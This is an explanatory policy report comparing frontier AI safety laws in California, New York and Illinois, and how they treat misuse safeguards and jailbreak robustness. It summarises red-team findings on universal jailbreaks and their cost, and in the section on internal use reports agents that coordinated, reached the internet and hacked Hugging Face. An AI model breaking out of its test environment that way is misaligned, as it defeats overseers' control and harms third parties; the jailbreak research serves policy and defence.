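# Frontier AI transparency laws and misuse safeguards: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act compared with performance standards

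## What misuse safeguards are, and three ways a law can regulate them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the most capable AI models. SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Both require the large companies that develop these models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address the danger that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers build safeguards against this, but neither law specifies how well the safeguards must work.

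### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues identify five current practices in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey from the AI policy research institute GovAI. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data before they train a model, and they can train the finished model to refuse. After release, they can monitor how people use the model and control who can use which abilities. The fifth practice is testing before release, which blocks nothing by itself but helps the developer decide what to block and whether to release the model at all.

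In practice, developers layer these measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, describes a typical arrangement. If a user asks for help producing a toxin, the model is trained to refuse. In case it doesn't, a fast classifier scans every conversation for biological, chemical or hacking content and passes anything suspicious to a slower model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some riskier uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can hold back the text while a further check runs. Users who keep trying may lose their accounts. Vetted scientists can apply for looser settings.

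The looser settings exist because safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested Astra's protected configuration for OpenAI, found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards on most requests in a dangerous field. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, defines "most" as more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

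The distinction matters because making a weapon takes more than one question. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk on his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies explains that the harmful projects that worry testers take many exchanges with a model, and that a universal jailbreak keeps working through all of them. In biology, OpenAI likewise worries less about one answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

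Two tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 show how much the measures can differ. Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran an automated attack on the model with 7,826 different harmful aims and collected 702 harmful answers, which covered every category of harm in the test. FAR.AI also attacked the model and found no universal jailbreak. Both results can be right, because hundreds of separate harmful answers do not amount to one dependable method of attack. Franco still concludes from his results that even the best-tested models break under sustained automated attack.

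Single failures can also be harmful. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026) points out that a narrow jailbreak aimed at a high-risk field can be dangerous without being universal. OpenAI's own list of threats includes isolated failures that get an attacker past one decisive step.

### How well current safeguards hold

Much of the independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that testers posing as attackers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they attacked, and that the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

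The institute compared how much work it took to bypass the safeguards on two leading models, released six months apart, for requests about biological misuse. With the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than 7 hours, roughly forty times as long, and required an attack that nobody had used before.

That progress is uneven across types of misuse and types of model. Safeguards against biological misuse are among the strongest, and Davies puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about 5 hours there, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A user who has the weights can easily remove the trained refusals and turn off the monitors, and the developer can't patch a copy it no longer hosts.

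Safeguards do not improve by themselves as models become more capable. Across the models in a public attack contest, AISI found almost no correlation between general capability and resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. This is probably the most useful finding for legislators, because a law can influence that effort.

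These hours, however, are for experts, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. Developers have also sometimes helped the experts. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without certain guardrails, and access to the safety monitor's reasoning, none of which an outsider gets. Even when a model complies with a forbidden request, its answer may be wrong, or a beginner may not be able to use it.

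Expert hours may also be getting less useful as a measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so people no longer have to do all the searching. Developers also automate the search. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before launching it. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

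FAR.AI measures a model's resistance to jailbreaks by estimating what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would pay to find a universal one. In July 2026 it ran the same attacks on four models. It estimated that a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 would cost $58 if it had to work in every field tested, and $24 if it had to work only for hacking. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. The attacks did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts. Where none succeeded, it gives only a statistical lower bound on the cost, which was about $14,000 for these two models.

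GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, although AISI had broken GPT-5.6 in every round before launch. OpenAI had patched the reported attacks by the time it released the model. The attackers also differed, and a model that withstands one may not withstand another. FAR.AI's headline prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI says that real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold for some models, and that a clean result does not certify a model as secure.

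Newer models do better on some measures. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from Gray Swan, a security company that also runs tests with OpenAI, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the chance is 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. These figures count single failures and don't directly measure how vulnerable a model is to universal jailbreaks. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance would give an attacker even odds of success after about 50 tries, and a 5.7% chance after about 12. Real attempts are not independent, however, and the developer may close the account first. In Gray Swan's public contest that same month, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded.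 The success rate was 0.3% on the hardest model to break and 11.4% on the easiest.

There is less evidence from government testers on the latest models, because they need the companies' consent to test them. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give AISI new models to test. AISI did publish results on two OpenAI models in December, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but these covered the models' skill in a simulated company network, not their safeguards.

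In its section on jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists SecureBio and four private firms as outside testers. The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that drew out help with hacking, and the company added defences against them. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

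### Three kinds of rule

If resistance to misuse is a matter of how much time, effort or money misuse takes, a law can regulate it in at least three ways. The invented clauses below show how each would apply to AI help with biological weapons.

A performance standard sets the result that a safeguard must achieve and leaves the method to the developer:

> No developer may offer a frontier model to the public if a qualified tester, given five hours, can find a universal jailbreak for requests about making biological weapons.

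A prescribed process lists steps that the developer must take, and a developer that takes them has complied, whatever the result:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must train the model to refuse requests about making biological weapons, filter the model's inputs and outputs for such requests, and pay for forty hours of outside testing.

A duty to disclose and follow leaves both the level and the steps to the developer, but binds the developer to its own account of them:

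> A developer must publish a description of how it stops its frontier models from helping to make biological weapons, and must do what the description says.

The outcome for AISI's two models, the one whose safeguards were broken in 10 minutes and the one whose safeguards held for more than 7 hours, depends on the clause. The five-hour standard keeps the weaker model off the market and allows the stronger one. Under the prescribed process, both are legal if their developers did the training and filtering and paid for the testing. Under the duty to disclose and follow, compliance depends on what each company wrote. The weaker model's developer has complied if it promised only to train its models to refuse, and did so. If the stronger model's developer promised ten hours of resistance and the model lasted only seven, the developer has broken the law, even though its model is much safer.

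Real rules can mix these elements. If a company writes a numerical target into its published plan, its duty to follow the plan works rather like a performance standard it chose for itself. A performance standard, in turn, needs a test that somebody has to define. The five-hour clause is useless until the law specifies who counts as a qualified tester and how much access that person gets, as the two verdicts on GPT-5.6 show.

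FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published alongside its leaderboard, is the closest thing to a ready-made performance standard. It defines a set of known attacks that a frontier model should withstand, all of which other developers already defend against. The standard has no legal force, though FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act take the third form, as does a law enacted in Illinois. This report calls them framework laws. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach in which companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks this is the right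 place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. FAR.AI objects that developers who describe their safeguards in their own terms mostly compare a model with its predecessor, so outsiders can learn that it has improved but not whether it is secure.

No safeguard on the market is perfect, and the best are much better than the worst. Should the law set a minimum level of protection for every developer, or should it require each developer to declare its own level and keep to it?

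## How a duty to make models safe became a duty to publish and follow a framework

Legislators first tried to set a minimum safety standard for every developer. In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which required developers to take reasonable care over their safeguards and banned the release of models that remained too dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar duty in June 2025, and the state repealed that duty the following March. Both states now require developers to publish and follow a framework instead, and Illinois has since adopted a similar law.

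### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which mainly meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable such harm, and "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards". If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

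Reasonable care is a standard that courts already use in negligence cases, where they ask what a careful person in the same position would have done. The bill listed four things for a court to weigh:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

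None of these was conclusive. A company could therefore have fully followed its own protocol and still lost in court because the protocol was poor. It would also have struggled to defend safeguards that an expert could break in 10 minutes if a rival's held for 7 hours.

This duty was closer to a performance standard than the current framework laws in California and New York are, but it was loosely defined. The bill set no test or numerical limit for unreasonable risk, so a developer would have had to judge for itself what risk was unreasonable, and a court might later have disagreed.

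SB 1047 would also have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and make sure that they could shut the model down completely, including every copy under their control. From 2026, they would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with all of these duties, including the duty of reasonable care.

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 were stricter. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a draft from April, would have exempted developers that could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. By June that exemption was being removed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June version, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance"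 that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. In a July letter, Anthropic objected to this as "broad pre-harm enforcement", because the state would enforce standards for safety protocols before any harm had occurred.

The bill's sponsors conceded much of this in August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that they had replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threats to public safety. A first violation could still bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

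After the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the bill cautious support. In a letter quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), he welcomed the requirement that companies adopt some safety protocol, "whose details are up to them", and be honest with the public about it. This is close to what SB 53 requires. He also counted a clearer standard of care among the bill's benefits because it would deter harm, but SB 53 has no such standard.

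Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 amid concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Elon Musk and Anthropic cautiously supported it. The Assembly committee had defended the June version of the bill as the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect, and argued that developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments.

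Newsom argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (29 September 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

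Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers, as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

Newsom's complaint about size applies equally to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later and which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two bills differ more in what they require of the developers they cover.

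### The working group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Under the group's "trust but verify" approach, developers would disclose how they manage risk, and outsiders would have ways to check. The report covers transparency, third-party risk assessment, whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting, and it draws lessons from the histories of the internet, consumer products and energy policy.

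Wiener put these ideas into SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), described a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Large developers would have to write, publish and implement a safety protocol, but the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for it. The bill left out the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing dangerous models. In place of the shutdown duty, a developer would only have to state whether it could shut a model down.

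The committee also strengthened the draft by requiring developers to disclose when a model exceeded their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to report within 24 hours any incident that posed an imminent threat. Because the working group had recommended third-party assessments, the committee added a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. These audits would have been narrower than those in SB 1047, because the auditor would have checked only whether a company complied with its own protocol.

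By September, legislators had also removed the audits, which the committee's analysis of SB 53 that month lists among the many provisions cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the Attorney General lost the power to update the definition by regulation. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

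They also simplified what developers must disclose. This change drew less attention than the loss of the audits, but it may matter as much for misuse safeguards. The July draft required developers to explain how they assessed the effectiveness of their mitigations (measures to reduce risk, including safeguards) and how far outsiders could reproduce those assessments. When they released a model, they had to publish the results of the assessments and state how much access outside testers had before the release and what limits they had placed on those testers.

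The final version requires much less. The framework must describe the developer's approach to applying mitigations, reviewing whether they are adequate and using third parties to assess them. The report published with each model must summarise the risk assessments and their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and other steps taken under the framework. The developer need not disclose in it how long the testers had or what was withheld from them, although both can affect the verdict on a safeguard.

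Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a network of technology executives, opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to the September analysis, some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest cuts to the bill.

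### New York's two versions

While California was moving towards disclosure, New York's legislature passed a bill much more like SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025, required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model. It also barred them from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

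On paper, the New York bill went further than California's SB 1047 in two ways. It required developers to implement appropriate safeguards, while SB 1047 required only that they take reasonable care to do so. It also let the Attorney General seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, without waiting for harm or an imminent threat. But unlike SB 1047, it did not impose a shutdown duty or require audits.

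Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In a memorandum quoted in the law firm DWT's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". New York governors often sign bills on such terms, and the follow-up bill that makes the agreed changes is called a chapter amendment.

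The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that largely follows SB 53. The new article dropped the duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the ban on risky deployments, and it lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. In return, the state gained a new office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. The act suggests using that power to require more reporting and publication, but does not mention minimum standards for safeguards.

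Hochul's complaint that the 2025 text lacked specificity was fair. It did not define which safeguards were appropriate or how much risk was unreasonable, so a developer would have had to guess before each release. But the new text is no more specific about how well a safeguard must work, and leaves that to the developer. Legislators could have addressed her complaint by defining a test instead.

The legislature said it wrote the new version because the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. It also declared in its findings that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". That phrase is all that remains of the earlier duty, and it has no binding force because it appears in the statement of intent.

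Some summaries still describe the repealed text. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk and a $100 million threshold for computing costs in New York. The current act sets the catastrophic risk threshold at more than 50 people and no longer has a threshold for computing costs.

### Illinois brings back the audit

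Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and list of framework topics are almost the same as California's. It has the same penalties and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as New York's law, and it also makes large developers register with the state and pay for the law's administration. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028.

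Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit starting on the same date, two years before the audits dropped from SB 53 would have begun. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

| Version | Duty concerning safeguards | Bans release of models that are too risky? | Independent audits | Maximum civil penalty |
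|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024 and vetoed | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards | Yes | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53, drafts of summer 2025 | Publish and implement own protocol | No | Yearly from 2030 | $10 million |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Publish and follow own framework | No | None | $1 million |
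| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 and since repealed | Implement appropriate safeguards | Yes | None | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Publish and follow own framework | No | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Publish and follow own framework, from 2028 | No | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The audits were the most disputed part of the Illinois bill. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection would have been stronger against SB 1047, whose auditors would have had to decide what counted as reasonable care. An Illinois auditor mostly compares a company's conduct with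 its own document, although that too becomes subjective if the document is vague.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the Illinois bill, as did Anthropic. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that the company still thought the federal government was well placed to lead, but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. Pritzker presented the law as a substitute for federal action, and blamed the lack of federal action on politicians' ties to the industry. Only five senators voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously.

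Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, called it "a huge step forward" but said a company could do everything it promised, and have an auditor confirm it, and still have a model that is too risky to release. He wants outside evaluators to also judge whether the model is safe enough to release.

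## Working out who is covered and what must be done

A company's obligations under SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on how much computing it used to train its models, how much revenue it had last year and, for New York, where its models run. The computing and revenue tests are the same in both enacted texts, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's copy of the bill that gave the RAISE Act its current wording.

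### Computing power, revenue and place

Both laws define a "foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The 10^26 operations that make it a frontier model include those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

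A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run, possibly months before it has a model that anyone could jailbreak. A company that downloads somebody else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing is probably not a frontier developer, even if it removes the trained refusals, because the definition depends on the computing that "the person has used".

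The computing test also leaves out specialised models, such as those trained only on protein sequences, and general models below the threshold, however weak their safeguards. California's legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and the state might then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is difficult now because neither law requires developers to publish how much computing they used.

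A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so its status can change every January. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner. Revenue from any business counts, so a small AI lab inside a big conglomerate is classed as large. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions but sold little is not large, however capable its model is.

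The third test applies only in New York, whose law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. SB 53 has no such limit, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that the California law may therefore apply to companies outside the state. New York's limit probably makes little difference for a chatbot that anyone in the country can use.

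New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California has no academic exemption, but SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Both laws require large developers to manage "catastrophic risk" and define it in the same way. The definition determines which misuse safeguards the laws reach. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer will materially contribute to a disaster by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. All the harm must come from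 a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things.

The first is "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This part of the definition fits misuse safeguards best because it covers a model that helps someone who means harm. Neither law defines "expert-level", so developers have to decide how good an answer must be to count.

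The second is a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, carried out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That condition excludes much of the hacking that worries testers. If a criminal uses a jailbreak to get attack code from a model, reads it, and runs the attack himself, he is supervising, so the risk falls outside the definition even if the damage could reach $2 billion. The risk may fall inside it if he instead gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work alone all weekend. Neither law explains how much supervision is "meaningful". As agents take on longer tasks alone, more jailbreaks used for hacking are likely to fall within the definition without any change in the law.

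The California Legislature had a broader concern in its findings, where it listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers from malicious use and malfunction, without any condition about human supervision.

The third is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This fits a model that acts against the people running it much better than one that obeys a user who has jailbroken it, because the model itself must do the evading, and in a jailbreak the user normally does it. One could still argue that every serious jailbreak qualifies, since a jailbroken model has escaped some of its developer's restrictions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds a condition that the evasion must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute uses those words in its definition of a critical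 safety incident and attaches no such condition to this part of the catastrophic risk definition.

Both laws exclude three kinds of risk, including risk from the federal government's lawful activity and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The exclusion that matters most for jailbreaks covers information already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. It applies if a jailbreak makes a model reproduce a passage from a chemistry textbook. But a developer cannot invoke it by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same dangerous answer.

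This exclusion is harder to apply to a model that collects scattered public facts, puts them in order and corrects the user's mistakes. Each fact may be public, but the tailored plan probably isn't available anywhere in similar form. Since OpenAI expects attackers to need this kind of repeated troubleshooting, the definition probably still covers the most serious biological misuse.

Many harmful jailbreaks fall outside the laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Ordinary fraud is the clearest case. If scammers use a jailbroken model to write messages that trick thousands of people out of their savings, humans are directing the scheme, and the losses come from many separate incidents that are unlikely to add up to $1 billion. The definition includes "theft by false pretense", but only when a model commits it without meaningful human supervision and on an enormous scale.

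A jailbreak that helps someone build a conventional bomb is not covered, even if the bomb could kill 60 people, because ordinary explosives are not on the list of weapons. Sexual images of real people and encouragement of suicide are not covered either.

Both acts leave in place other laws that may apply to these harms. The New York Attorney General's new AI unit will also enforce rules on harmful intimate images and on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act stops a developer from weakening its safeguards against scams.

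### The duties and their deadlines

Some duties apply to every frontier developer, and the more demanding ones only to large developers.

| Duty | Who | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics |
| Keep the framework current | Large | Review it at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Same |
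| Publish a transparency report with basic facts | All | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large | By the same release | Same |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
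| Report critical safety incidents | All | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | Yes, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Same |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | All, with more for large developers | Yes | No equivalent |
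| File a disclosure statement and help pay for oversight | Large | No equivalent | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renew every two years |

California and New York require frameworks to cover the same topics, but only New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. Morrison Foerster calls the two states' requirements identical, but a brief outline of the company's approach might satisfy California and not New York. A company that publishes one framework for both states would be wise to write it to New York's standard.

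The basic transparency report contains little about safety. It gives the developer's website and contact method, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue can therefore release a model without publishing any safeguard test results.

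Developers can put this information in a system card. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Both laws define "deployment" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving selected customers early access normally counts as deployment, but giving outsiders the model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not, so a developer can have its safeguards tested before a report is due.

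Large developers must also report to the state on models that nobody outside the company can use. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) explains that this is because AI companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

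Both laws require a confidential summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. How often a company makes these assessments, and how thorough they are, depends mainly on its own framework. *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), a local news report, overstates this duty. It describes a requirement to submit quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks.

### Registering in New York

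California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. This is formally the closest either law comes to a licence, but the conditions do not depend on how safe the model is, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

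The statement mostly identifies the company. It gives the names the developer does business under, its main address, its New York offices and three people officials can contact. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date.

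DIGIT, the office in New York's Department of Financial Services that administers the act, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect under the codified law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). In September, the office hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The statute requires developers to pay "pro rata shares" but does not explain how to calculate them, and the governor's September announcement did not specify how much each developer would pay.

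DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed. This may be the most useful part of registration for outsiders, who will be able to see which companies accept that they are large frontier developers and challenge the list if they think a company is missing.

### No required level of robustness

Neither law sets a level of robustness for safeguards or contains the word "jailbreak". A developer does not have to show that its safeguards can withstand an expert for a certain number of hours, make a jailbreak cost a certain amount, or keep an attacker's success rate below a certain percentage.

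The laws do not even require particular safeguards, such as refusal training or filters on the model's output.

Both governors have talked about going further. StateScoop reports that in September Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system of independent safety audits and to explore more requirements for frontier developers. Hochul told reporters the same month that New York could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI, according to Spangler. A kill switch would help a company stop a dangerous model but would not make the model harder to jailbreak.

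### One developer's calendar

Suppose a private company in San Francisco called Quillon begins training a general-purpose model in November 2026. The training will take 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. Quillon plans to release the model as a chatbot across the United States on 15 March 2027. Its revenue was $300 million in 2025 and $800 million in 2026.

Quillon becomes a frontier developer when training begins, but it is not yet a large one because its revenue in the previous calendar year was below $500 million. It becomes large on 1 January 2027, when its 2026 revenue starts to count. Neither law gives a newly large developer a grace period, so Quillon should write its framework before the end of 2026.

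| Date | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026, training begins | Start complying with the rules on incidents, false statements and whistleblowers | Law not yet in force; registration portal opens |
| 1 January 2027 | Have a framework published and in use; give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company | Have a detailed framework published and in use; have a disclosure statement filed; pay a share of DIGIT's costs when charged |
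| By 15 March 2027, release | Publish the transparency report, with risk summaries | Same; one document can serve both states |
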